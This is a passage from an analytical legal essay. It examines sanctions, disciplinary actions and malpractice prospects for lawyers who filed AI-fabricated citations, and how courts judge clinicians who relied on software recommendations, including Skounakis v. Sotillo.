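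Doell had the brief and could have looked up the cases. But he lacked the authority to challenge a lawyer with thirty years' experience, and his superiors had given him only technical edits to do. Robinson called his position "untenable" and reduced his penalty because he lacked authority, but she still found that he had broken the rule.

### The firm's own tool

Robinson relied on a ruling from the year before, *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming penalised three lawyers in a lawsuit over an allegedly defective hoverboard. One of them, Rudwin Ayala, had drafted requests to keep certain evidence from the jury. He uploaded them to MX2.law, an AI tool that his firm, Morgan & Morgan, had apparently built in-house, and told it to "add more case law". Eight of the nine cases in the finished document were invented. His supervisor, Michael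 Morgan, and the local counsel, Taly Goody, apparently never received a copy before filing, but the document had their electronic signatures.

Judge Kelly Rankin did not need to decide whether Morgan and Goody had given Ayala standing permission to sign for them or merely knew that he did it. Either way, they had made no inquiry, and "blind reliance" on another lawyer can breach Rule 11 even if that lawyer is experienced. He fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and he fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. The firm's ownership of the tool did not help any of them. Rankin noted that Morgan and Ayala worked at a large firm with presumably deep resources, and he considered Ayala's apparent access to a proper research database when setting the fine.

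Rankin said the case might have been closer if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry. He also thought a reader would have seen warning signs, because the invented cases had no page references and gave only a year where lawyers normally give a full date. But in Cooper's case in Kansas, the citation to *Hockett* had a docket number, a Westlaw number, a page reference and a full date. A lawyer reading that brief for oddities would have found nothing wrong with the citation, and could have discovered the problem only by looking it up.

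The fines support the same conclusion. Morgan and Goody, who read nothing, and Cooper, who read everything, paid $1,000 each. Joe and Kula also read nothing but paid $3,000 each. They accepted no blame, whereas Rankin found the other three honest and apologetic. Accepting blame therefore seems to have lowered Cooper's fine by about $2,000, while reading the brief seems to have made no difference. Two judges and five fines can't prove much, though, particularly as lawyers had another year of warnings between the two rulings.

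Mark Gifford, writing for the Wyoming bar's Office of Bar Counsel, called the ruling in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) a "warning shot" to local counsel.

### Local counsel who own up

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware went further in rewarding candour. The judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the errors although he said he had received the filing at the last minute.

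Other judges have treated local counsel in this position differently. In a January 2026 case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the New York lawyer who drafted the faulty filing had to pay a monetary sanction, but the local lawyer did not. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) attributes this to the local lawyer's prompt admission, extra training and steps to prevent a repeat. He still had to send the decision and his AI policy to a local bar association, as a reminder that local counsel have their own duties under Rule 11. A Mississippi judge was harsher in a case where lawyers on both sides had filed nonexistent citations. According to Spill's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides, Rubberstamping by Local Counsel*, the judge credited the local lawyers for accepting responsibility and reporting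 themselves, but still disqualified them, fined them $1,000 each and referred them to the bar.

The judge found that the Delaware lawyer had broken the rules, and so did not formally excuse him. Leniency for admitting the error is easy to defend, because an admission saves the court an investigation, and the lawyers in *Mata* and *Lnu* showed how much trouble a cover-up causes.

Leniency for a lawyer who received the brief late is harder to justify. Cooper also got his drafts on the due date, and Robinson did not reduce his fine for that reason. A local lawyer who gets a brief an hour before it is due may be unable to review it properly, but he can refuse to sign it or ask the court for an extension. If a late draft gets him a lighter sanction, the out-of-state team has less reason to send the next one early, and he has less reason to insist that they do.

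The fines do little to encourage checking. In the earlier example, looking up 20 citations took an hour and cost $400. If a local lawyer expects a $1,000 fine when a brief turns out to contain a fake citation, checking saves him money only if the chance of that is above 40%. If an apology reduces the fine to nothing, the fine gives him no reason to check. A public finding of misconduct may worry him more than the money.

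### Verifying in person

California's courts have described the duty in more demanding terms. On 10 July 2026, the First District Court of Appeal ordered Carlton Floyd, a lawyer in Eureka, to pay $1,500 over an appeal brief with AI-generated fake quotations and other faulty citations. The court ruled that lawyers have a nondelegable duty to personally verify all their authorities before submitting them, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026).

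A "nondelegable" duty to check citations makes a lawyer answerable if nobody checks them, whereas a duty to check them "personally" requires the lawyer to do it himself. Suppose a partner asks an associate to look up every case in a brief, then goes through the results before signing. The partner has not relied blindly on anyone, so he could argue under *Wadsworth* that his inquiry was reasonable even if one bad citation remained. Read literally, the California rule would put him in breach even if the associate made no mistakes, though the breach would probably be hard to discover.

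In *Quinteros v. Harbor Distributing*, decided in June 2026, the First District also approved penalties against a law firm and three of its lawyers for false citations in an employment case. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in September (California Courts Newsroom, *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). Rule 11 also makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Rankin nevertheless did not penalize Morgan & Morgan, because the firm had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala did and had since added a warning that users must verify the output.

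### Checking the other side's citations

In the Kansas case, Overstock's lawyers found the false citations and listed them in a table attached to their reply. Robinson did not notice for months, because the docket entries did not indicate any allegation of misconduct. When she did, she struck the false material, which removed all but three of the cases in Seth's brief. But because she had started the sanctions process herself, Rule 11 did not allow her to make Lexos's lawyers pay Overstock's legal fees.

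Lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications can lose the chance to recover fees. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the entire $10,000 sanction went to the court. The judges considered the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side its fees. That side's lawyers had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's own order, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*.

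Opponents who check for errors often get paid for it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) collects several examples. An Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 to a party whose lawyers had spotted the errors and kept detailed bills. In Arizona, a company recovered its fees after filing its own request for Rule 11 sanctions, the step that makes a fee award possible. In the New York case *Flycatcher v. Affable*, one defendant's lawyers first wrote privately to the lawyer responsible, then told the court when he did nothing. The judge eventually entered a default judgment against that lawyer's client. But another New York judge refused fees to a defendant who had joined a dispute over fake cases late and had not mentioned the cases in its own reply.

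That last refusal can be explained without a duty to check, because fee awards compensate for work and the defendant could not show that it had done any on the fakes. *Noland* is harder to explain this way, because the winning side had paid lawyers to answer a frivolous appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) calls detection "a form of financial self-defense" under *Noland*. That phrase describes the decision better than the article's title does, because the lawyers lost money they might otherwise have recovered, but the court did not punish them.

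In *Torres v. Munoz*, a dispute between former partners over shared custody of a dog, a client lost an argument on appeal because his own lawyer had not checked the cases she cited. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without challenging them, then drafted a proposed order that cited both as real, and the trial judge adopted it. On appeal, Torres argued that the judge had been wrong to rely on invented law. The ABA Journal reports that the appeals court agreed in March 2026 but held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had put the cases into the order. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture, but they declined because doing so would have excused the lawyer's failure to verify what she submitted.

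The result is uncomfortable because Munoz benefited from a forfeiture that began with her own lawyer's fake citations. It is also weaker support for a duty to check opponents' citations than it first appears, because Torres's lawyer had by then filed the citations herself, so the court could rely on the ordinary duty of anyone who submits a document.

Many lawyers reject any wider duty. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* says lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no affirmative duty to investigate every filing by the other side. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Rule 11 supports his view, because lawyers certify the documents they present, not those their opponents present. A general duty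 would also let careless lawyers shift costs onto careful ones, whose clients would pay for checking both sides' briefs.

April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, replies that reading the other side's cases is already part of representing a client well. A Minneapolis court said in *Nuvola v. Wright* that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of their opponent's cases, but it declined to sanction a lawyer who had not done one, because he had cited no fake cases himself. The Seventh Circuit said in *Dec v. Mullin* that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors gave it "pause, albeit to a lesser degree". At a 2026 hearing in *Landberg v. City of New York*, a lawyer for the city explained that she had focused only on the part of the brief that concerned her client. One of the judges told the lawyers that they too had a responsibility to alert the court.

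These judges plainly expect opponents to check, but none of them fined a lawyer solely for missing the other side's fakes. Dawson's argument works for a cited case that a lawyer has to answer, because she can't rebut a decision she hasn't read. It is much weaker for a minor citation on an undisputed point, where she might reasonably spend her client's money on something else.

### What a signature certifies

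A lawyer who writes and signs a brief now certifies that the cases exist and support the argument. Robinson's reasoning suggests that the lawyer also certifies some knowledge of the tool, because she treated Seth's failure to understand ChatGPT as part of his violation. He could not have remedied that failure by apologising for a single mistake.

A supervisor makes the same certification about the brief and is also expected to have a system for checking citations. Joe's ban on AI was not such a system, because it left his firm exposed to whatever co-counsel sent over. Good procedures can protect a firm, but not necessarily a partner who signs a motion without reading it. Morgan's firm had training in place and escaped a penalty, but Morgan was still penalized.

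The rulings make the least practical sense when applied to co-signers. Read literally, they require each of five signers to look up the same 20 cases, at a total cost of $2,000 in the earlier example. The first lookup is worth its $400 cost, but if it catches 95% of the fakes, a second can save at most $50 of the $1,000 expected loss. Hand's formula would therefore require one careful check, with the other signers confirming that it had happened. The Kansas lawyers fell short of even this standard, because each of the four assumed that Seth or someone else was handling the citations, and apparently nobody asked.

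Robinson suggests that lawyers who had nothing to do with a brief leave their names off it. That would solve much of this, but it may not fully protect them. Her survey of earlier penalties includes *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a 2025 Oklahoma case in which a lawyer of record who had not signed the filing paid $2,000 and a signer who had not reviewed it paid $1,000.

A lawyer who answers a brief without noticing that it cites an invented case risks a rebuke and the loss of her fees. If she repeats the case in her own filing, she has vouched for it as fully as if she had found it herself, because her opponent's signature covers only the opponent's filing.

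## Suspensions, bar referrals and client lawsuits

A court fine punishes a lawyer for one document in one case, but a licensing body decides whether the lawyer can keep practising and can attach conditions that a judge may have no power to impose. In July 2026 an Illinois appeals court fined a lawyer $15,000, or $1,500 for each false citation or quotation. It also considered ordering him to take further legal training but concluded that the rule it was applying might not authorise that, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. The court had its opinion sent to the state's disciplinary commission.

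### Negligence and lying in Colorado

One of the earliest suspensions over ChatGPT came in *People v. Crabill*. In April 2023 a client hired Zachariah Crabill's firm to undo a $31,350 judgment in a vehicle dispute. Crabill had been licensed since October 2021 and had never drafted a motion of this kind. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Stipulation to Discipline Pursuant to C.R.C.P. 242.19* (2023), an agreed account of the facts, he spent six and a half hours by his own estimate adapting the firm's old motions, then used ChatGPT to "bolster" the legal authorities. He trusted the program because he had tested it in April and confirmed some of its answers online. This time he did not read the cases or look them up. He sent the draft to a paralegal and his acting supervisor on 1 May and filed it on the evening of 4 May.

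The next morning, about an hour before the hearing, Crabill texted the paralegal that his ChatGPT citations were "garbage" and that he could not find the cases in Lexis. He did not tell the judge. When the judge raised the problem, Crabill blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit admitting that he had used ChatGPT.

In *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023), Colorado's Presiding Disciplinary Judge approved a suspension of a year and a day. Crabill had to serve 90 days, and the judge stayed the rest on condition that he complete two years of probation, which included a one-day ethics course. Two of the four breaches listed concern carelessness (the duties of competence and diligence), and two concern dishonesty (knowingly making a false statement to a court, and conduct involving deceit).

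Under the stipulation, Crabill was negligent in relying on ChatGPT but acted knowingly when he left the motion in place and misled the judge. Under the American Bar Association standards that Colorado follows, negligence that causes little or no harm generally calls for an admonition, while knowingly leaving false material before a court calls for suspension. The parties based the suspension on the knowing misconduct. If Crabill had told the truth when the hearing opened, the same standards would have pointed to an admonition. The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases* (2023) also treats the case as mainly about the cover-up. But because the stipulation was a settlement, nobody had to argue about what sanction the unchecked citations deserved on their own. It was also reached with a recently bereaved and inexperienced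 lawyer, and by its own terms it has no effect in anyone else's case.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

England's High Court took carelessness more seriously two years later, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp gave the court's judgment on two cases.

In the first, trainee barrister Sarah Forey had written the legal grounds for a man seeking temporary housing from Haringey council. She cited five cases that did not exist, one of them under the citation number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor said he could not find the cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre that had instructed her, changed "I" and "me" to "we" and had it sent. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, but later said that she might have drawn on AI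 summaries in search results without realising what they were. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, was a claim for £89.4 million. A court assistant listed 45 citations in the claimant's papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on it without checking. One of the fake cases was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp took that as a sign that Hussain had not meant to deceive anyone, since such an attempt "was always going to fail".

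She then set out what a court can do about false citations, and most of these powers depend on how culpable the lawyer was.

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public admonishment | Rarely enough on its own |
| Wasted costs order, which makes the lawyer pay | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that cost another party money |
| Striking out the case | Used weeks earlier against a former solicitor who cited 25 nonexistent cases |
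| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Contempt proceedings (up to two years in prison) | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police (up to life in prison) | Deliberate falsehood intended to interfere with justice |

Forey's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, because she had either inserted the fakes deliberately or lied about using AI. Sharp decided against them, partly because Forey was so junior and partly because proceedings against her alone could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. Sharp referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and asked it to look at those supervisors too. She referred Hussain and Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which she wanted to consider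 Amadigwe's weak response to the council's letters and whether he had made sure that Forey was competent. She did not list his failure to look up Forey's citations before filing, though the signers in Kansas paid fines for much the same omission.

A later tribunal decision shows that a lawyer can be referred to a regulator even when judges rule out contempt. Barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman used ChatGPT to draft an immigration appeal that cited a fake case, and then failed to admit it. According to Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT*, the judges ruled out contempt because he had not known that the program could invent authorities, but still referred him to the Bar Standards Board.

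Sharp also demanded "practical and effective measures" from managing partners and from heads of chambers, who lead the offices that barristers share. She said that courts hearing similar cases in future would ask whether those leaders had taken such measures. She found that there was already plenty of guidance but that it had not worked, and she invited the professional bodies to consider urgently what else to do.

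### What the regulators did next

Much of the response was more guidance. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its advice in November 2025, as Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* reports. The SRA expanded its supervision guidance to cover AI in June 2026, according to New Law Journal. In August it published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which tells solicitors to be assured that every case they name is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. Relying on an AI tool's output would not be a defence. But firms can decide how to meet this standard, so the SRA does not seem to demand the personal verification that California's courts require.

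In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant), the Upper Tribunal's immigration judges announced a change to the form that starts a judicial review. The lawyer must now sign a statement of truth that each authority exists, can be found from its citation and supports the point. The statement does not mention the accuracy of quotations. A lawyer could sign it without reading the cases, but one who signs it over false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral and will find it hard to argue that reading them was somebody else's job.

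The same judges also tested Google's AI search by asking about *Horleston*, a nonexistent case that an adviser had cited. It named judges who had supposedly decided the case, and gave different names each time the question changed slightly. All of them had sat in the Court of Appeal at the time, so a lawyer who used the AI search to check the citation could easily have been reassured.

The Upper Tribunal took a stricter view of supervisors than the Kansas court did. In Kansas, Judge Robinson fined the lawyer who wrote the brief more than the senior lawyers who signed it unread. The Upper Tribunal thought that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own. That makes sense where the junior has neither the experience to doubt the software nor the authority to ask for more time, but it seems harsh on a supervisor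 whose junior has concealed the use of AI.

### Which conduct rules apply

Disciplinary charges over AI mostly use old rules on competence, candour and supervision. Their wording differs in ways that matter.

| Duty | Colorado lawyers | English solicitors | English barristers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Represent clients competently and diligently | Provide a competent service | Provide a competent standard of work |
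| Candour | Never knowingly make a false statement to a court | Do not mislead the court, by act or omission | Do not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court |
| Supervision | Not charged in *Crabill* | Supervise effectively and remain accountable for others' work | Give trainees a suitable programme under a trained supervisor |

In Colorado, a lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case breaks the competence rule but not the candour rule, which applies only to lawyers who act knowingly. The solicitors' rule doesn't require knowledge, so a solicitor can break it through carelessness.

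### Struck off without an allegation of dishonesty

That wording mattered in the most serious disciplinary decision so far, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026). Kumar practised immigration law in England as a registered foreign lawyer. In January 2026 the SRA brought proceedings over his conviction for knowingly employing a client who had no right to work. Kumar represented himself and used AI to draft his written answer. In April the SRA's lawyer pointed out errors in his citations and referred him to *Ayinde*. Kumar apologised and sent corrections the next day, but he had drafted these with AI too, and they were also wrong. One quoted the word "prosecutor" from a judgment that does not contain it. He said he lacked the expertise to verify the output.

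The tribunal struck Kumar off in August and said it would have done so for either matter alone. The SRA had not alleged dishonesty. The tribunal faulted Kumar for failing to check his work or consider whether the tools were reliable, and gave "very substantial weight" to his repetition of the errors after a warning. It refused to treat the fact that he was representing himself as mitigation, because he stood to benefit from the false material.

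Kumar lost his registration, a harsher penalty than Crabill's 90-day suspension, although Crabill lied to a judge and nobody called Kumar's AI errors dishonest. But Kumar had ignored a specific warning, which is worse than ordinary carelessness, and he described his own errors as reckless. The tribunal was also going to strike him off for his conviction, so its view of the AI charge alone did not change the outcome. It left other panels free to decide differently on different facts.

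All four cases that the judgment examines are real, although ComplexDiscovery describes Kumar's authorities as AI inventions and the tribunal's summary refers to nonexistent cases. Kumar gave two of the four real cases the wrong citations and relied on the other two for propositions they did not support. The tribunal did not regard typing errors in citations as misconduct, but it did treat the unsupported propositions as misconduct, which Kumar could have discovered only by reading the cases.

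### Many referrals, few outcomes

One database listed more than 1,000 judicial decisions dealing with AI hallucinations by May 2026, according to an Eleventh Circuit opinion. Completed disciplinary cases are far rarer. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, and several investigations were continuing, the Law Gazette reported. Some firms report themselves, as Pinsent Masons did over misleading letters to a court (Global Legal Post, *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*). Judges refer others. Two solicitors and their firm were referred over an appeal involving a micro bar (Solicitor News, *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*, 2026).

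The SRA was already prosecuting Kumar, so his case did not begin with a referral. The tribunal said that no one had litigated a lawyer's use of AI there before his case. Hussain's referral, by then more than a year old, had therefore not led to a contested hearing there.

Florida appeals courts tend to warn people who represent themselves and refer lawyers to the state bar. *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), an opinion posted that August, collects examples of both. In one of the referrals, by the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025), the opposing side had exposed the errors in its reply brief. The federal appeals court that covers Florida referred another lawyer in 2026. The title of the OECD's *Florida Lawyer Disciplined for Submitting AI-Generated Legal Briefs with Fake Citations* (2026) is premature, since a referral only starts the disciplinary process.

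A Maryland appeals court declined to refer a lawyer for discipline that August. ComplexDiscovery lists the court's reasons: the brief predated the state's leading decision on AI, the mistakes were not excessive and included no invented cases, the lawyer tried to correct them before the state filed its brief, and the state claimed no harm.

Two decisions from other countries imposed consequences short of striking a lawyer off. A solicitor in Victoria, Australia, lost the right to practise as a principal, and so to run his own firm, after he admitted that he had not verified an AI-generated list of cases. The Guardian's *Lawyer caught using AI-generated false citations in court case penalised* (2025) calls this the country's first professional sanction for AI use in a court case. In Ontario, the law society's tribunal ordered Shahr'yar Mazaheri, who was representing himself, to pay the law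 society C$31,150 in costs over invented cases. Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents* incorrectly calls this a fine. His licence had already been suspended since November 2024, so the order did not take away his right to practise.

### Why a client's lawsuit is harder to win

A client who wants compensation generally has to sue the lawyer for negligence, which is called legal malpractice in the United States. None of the rulings described so far came from such a suit, and no prominent decision has yet resolved a negligence suit over a fabricated citation.

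Breach would be easy to prove, because many judges have said that lawyers must check what they cite. Causation is much harder, because the client usually has to prove that the original case would have succeeded if the lawyer had argued it properly, which means trying that case inside the malpractice case.

A lawsuit by Crabill's client against him would probably have failed. After the hearing, Crabill filed a second motion with real citations, and the court denied that too. It explained that the facts did not meet the legal test for setting the judgment aside, and that the fictitious cases were not the reason for the denial. The client still owed $31,350, but would have owed it even if Crabill had not used ChatGPT. This did not matter in the disciplinary case, where potential harm was enough. Other clients had even less to claim for. Sethi's clients won their immigration appeal despite the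 fake citations, and Ayinde had his accommodation before the judge ruled on Forey's citations.

A client might have a stronger claim in a case like *Flycatcher v. Affable*, in which the judge entered a default judgment against a client because of his lawyer's conduct. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the case as a trademark and unfair competition dispute. The client could easily show that the lawyer had lost him his defence, but he would still have to show that the defence was a good one.

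Suppose a lawyer's fake citations destroy a $100,000 claim that had a 40% chance of success. If the client must prove that the claim would probably have succeeded, he recovers nothing for the lost claim. English courts can instead award damages for the lost chance, about $40,000 in this case. Under either approach, the client may also try to recover what he paid for the useless brief.

Clients with weak cases may be both the most exposed to fabrication and the least able to prove a loss. A lawyer who lacks good precedents has more reason to ask a chatbot for them, and may keep asking until it supplies something. Clients who contributed to the problem face a further obstacle. Al-Haroun, for example, could hardly blame Hussain for false research that Al-Haroun himself had supplied.

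### Clinicians

No disciplinary decision against a clinician comparable to those against Crabill and Kumar has become well known, although Sokol mentions referrals to the General Medical Council. As with lawyers, disciplining a careless doctor may be easier than suing one, because it doesn't require proof of what would have happened if the doctor had taken care.

Part of the reason may be a lack of evidence. A medical regulator investigating a doctor who accepted a wrong risk score would need to show that a competent doctor would have questioned the score for that patient, but the file might show only that the doctor approved it.

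## The doctor who followed a weight-loss program: Skounakis v. Sotillo

A family suing a doctor over a bad computer recommendation usually needs an expert witness to say what the doctor did wrong. In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), three appeals judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey had to decide whether another doctor could be that witness if he knew nothing about how the computer program worked.

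### Fifteen days on Cytomel

Melissa Sotillo, a specialist in obstetrics and gynaecology, was treating Michelle Skounakis to help her lose weight. She followed the Weight Loss & Wellness Program, a computer program designed by Dr. G's Franchising Companies. Skounakis had already received prescriptions for several drugs, including the appetite suppressant phendimetrazine. After almost six months her weight stopped falling, and Sotillo, still following the program, prescribed Cytomel, a brand of the thyroid hormone liothyronine. Skounakis died within 15 days. An autopsy showed that a clot and fatty plaque had completely blocked her left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart.

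Her husband, Emanuel, sued Sotillo, her practice and Dr. G's. One of his experts, the pharmacist Christine Stork, reported that phendimetrazine narrows the arteries and speeds up the heart, and that too much Cytomel can speed it up too. The other, the internist and cardiologist Bruce Decter, relied on Stork for the pharmacology and concluded that the two drugs had raised Skounakis's heart rate and torn a small plaque in the artery, where a clot then formed.

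Decter said that Sotillo had not taken a full medical history or done a full physical examination. The consent form called for a body mass index of at least 30, and Skounakis's was lower. Decter also said that Sotillo did not know about Cytomel's "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. It warns that large doses taken for weight loss can be life-threatening. According to *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018), a commentary from the law firm Holland & Knight, the warning also covers combining the drug with others such as phendimetrazine.

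Sotillo could have examined her patient, compared a number with a form and read a label without knowing anything about software. These checks would also have cost little. Suppose reading the label takes $25 of a doctor's time and a death counts as a $5 million loss. Under Hand's formula, the doctor should read the label if doing so would prevent more than one death per 200,000 patients.

Decter criticised Dr. G's on similar grounds. He said its program fell below the standard of care because it included both drugs even though their combined ill effects were "well known".

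### A cardiologist who was no software expert

After three years of evidence gathering, a judge barred Decter's opinions for three reasons. First, he was not qualified to assess Sotillo's work as a general practitioner. Second, he was not a software expert, so he could not criticise Dr. G's software. The judge said that nobody had given evidence of a defect in the software and that Decter "cannot possibly opine about the efficacy of the software". Third, his conclusions were "net opinions", New Jersey's term for expert conclusions without supporting facts or data. The judge refused to give Emanuel Skounakis time to find another expert, and a second judge then dismissed the case before trial because Skounakis had no expert report.

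The appeals judges at the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected all three reasons and sent the case back for trial. They said Decter objected to the program because it had recommended a combination of drugs that he believed had killed the patient. In their view, he "need not offer any" insight into the details of the software to say whether those drugs were appropriate for someone trying to lose weight, and his clinical experience qualified him to judge that.

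Weiss considers this part of the decision straightforward, because a physician is the right person to judge a prescription, whether the idea came from a colleague, a textbook or a program. The trial judge's approach would have required the family to find a software expert, presumably with access to a proprietary program, to support a criticism that a doctor could make from the drug label. A company could then have made itself harder to sue by revealing less about its product.

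The argument about software expertise concerned only the claim against Dr. G's. The opinion records no argument by Sotillo that she should be excused because she could not see how the program chose the drugs. Such an argument would be hard to make under the judges' reasoning, since Decter's criticisms of her did not depend on how the program worked. The program named two drugs whose risks anyone could look up, even if its method of choosing them was hidden.

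### Whose practice sets the standard

The ruling on Decter's medical qualifications may matter as much as the one on software. New Jersey law generally requires an expert who testifies against a specialist to practise in the same specialty. Weight-loss treatment was outside Sotillo's specialty and is not a recognised specialty of its own, so both sides agreed that the standard for a general practitioner applied. Decter qualified because he had spent most of the year before the treatment in active clinical practice, which included prescribing drugs and weighing their risks.

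The expert witness had prescribed Cytomel only for thyroid disease, and had never prescribed the other drugs in the case or treated anyone for weight loss. The Superior Court of New Jersey said these gaps in his experience affected how much weight his testimony deserved, but did not stop a jury from hearing it.

Doctors who used Dr. G's program therefore could not set their own standard of care. If the court had required a witness with a similar weight-loss practice, many of the available experts might have used similar software, and their habits would have become the standard. That could happen with the radiologists in the earlier example, who approve AI reports at a glance. Radiology is a recognised specialty, so a New Jersey family would generally need another radiologist as its witness, and might struggle to find one who worked differently.

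The judges also found that Decter had explained the "why and wherefore" of his opinion by tracing the steps from the drugs to the blocked artery. Because Sotillo had prescribed what the program recommended, Decter could also say that Dr. G's negligence had caused the death. The judges did not discuss whether Sotillo's own decision to prescribe broke the causal link between the program and the death. Weiss thinks courts would presumably hold that Sotillo had a nondelegable duty to exercise medical judgement whatever the program recommended. He also asks whether Dr. G's could have defended itself by telling doctors to read the drug labels. That question concerns the maker's duty, and the Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise* bears on it more directly.

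### How far the reasoning reaches

The ruling allowed Emanuel Skounakis to present Decter's opinions to a jury, but did not find anyone negligent. No public record appears to show whether the case went to trial or settled. The opinion is unpublished, so under New Jersey's rules it binds only the parties and is not precedent. Dr. G's program was conventional software, not machine learning.

That last difference limits how far the reasoning extends. A doctor could recognise from the recommendation itself that the drug combination was dangerous. But a machine-learning model may give good results for most patients and a bad one for a particular patient, with nothing in the output to distinguish them.

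*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of training slides by Mello, a Stanford law professor, illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. A hospital's AI tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25%. Before the hospital adopted the tool, nurses checked patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a less accurate calculator. The tool sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose vital signs are unusual because of his health problems and recent surgery. By the time his nurse notices that he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies.

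The nurse has no drug label to read, and the tool never issued an alert. An experienced nurse could still testify, much as Decter did, that a patient like Mr. Park needed close observation whatever the software showed. The defence would reply that the tool was more accurate than the calculator it replaced and that the nurse had no reason to doubt it. Mello notes that a model's opacity makes it hard to prove that a clinician was unreasonable to accept its output. If nurses with the tool catch more sepsis than nurses without it, the family may also struggle to prove causation, because they would have to show that Mr. Park would have survived under the old routine.

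Berz suggests that under English law, an AI tool's opacity can sometimes require a doctor to do more. In her example, a doctor stops investigating because an AI tool has not flagged a brain tumour. Relying on a tool recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance, would normally be reasonable. It might not be if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose or ignored evidence that pointed the other way. Berz argues that grave consequences and the lack of a discernible rationale may together be enough to require further inquiry. If conventional tests then confirm the output, the doctor can rely on it, however opaque it is.

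Under this approach, the brain-tumour patient's lawyer could use the lack of an explanation against the doctor. But the strength of that argument depends on whether further tests could have found the tumour. If none could have, a duty to inquire would not have shortened the delay.

### What 803 software cases had in common

Weiss expected more cases like *Skounakis* as treatment guidelines moved from doctors' pocket books into software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) looked for such cases and found few. Mello told Stanford Medicine that the signals from the courts about AI were "pretty faint", so she and Guha also included injuries involving conventional software, inside and outside health care.

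The policy brief reviews 803 cases and examines 51 decisions about physical injury in detail. It does not describe how the cases were found, and some of the 51 involve injuries unrelated to medicine. The figures therefore can't show how often medical software harms patients, or how often injured patients sue. The medical cases fell into three groups.

| What went wrong | Whom patients sue | Example |
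|---|---|---|
| Software for managing care or resources was faulty or badly maintained | The developer, the hospital or both | *Lowe v. Cerner*: a confusing screen led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they had not |
| A clinician consulted software about a patient's care, and harm followed | The developer, the clinician or both | *Sampson v. HeartWise*: a screening program wrongly classified a young man's heart as normal |
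| Software inside a medical device malfunctioned, or staff misused it | The clinician, the hospital or the developer | *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*: a mistake in reprogramming a pump led to a fatal dose of morphine |

*Skounakis* is one of the cases about software that a clinician consulted. In these cases, claims against doctors generally depend on what other specialists would have done, so plaintiffs use the same kind of evidence as in any malpractice case. Mello and Guha argue that a model can perform well for some groups of patients and badly for others, so a plaintiff may be unable to prove that the doctor should have known the output was unreliable for that patient.

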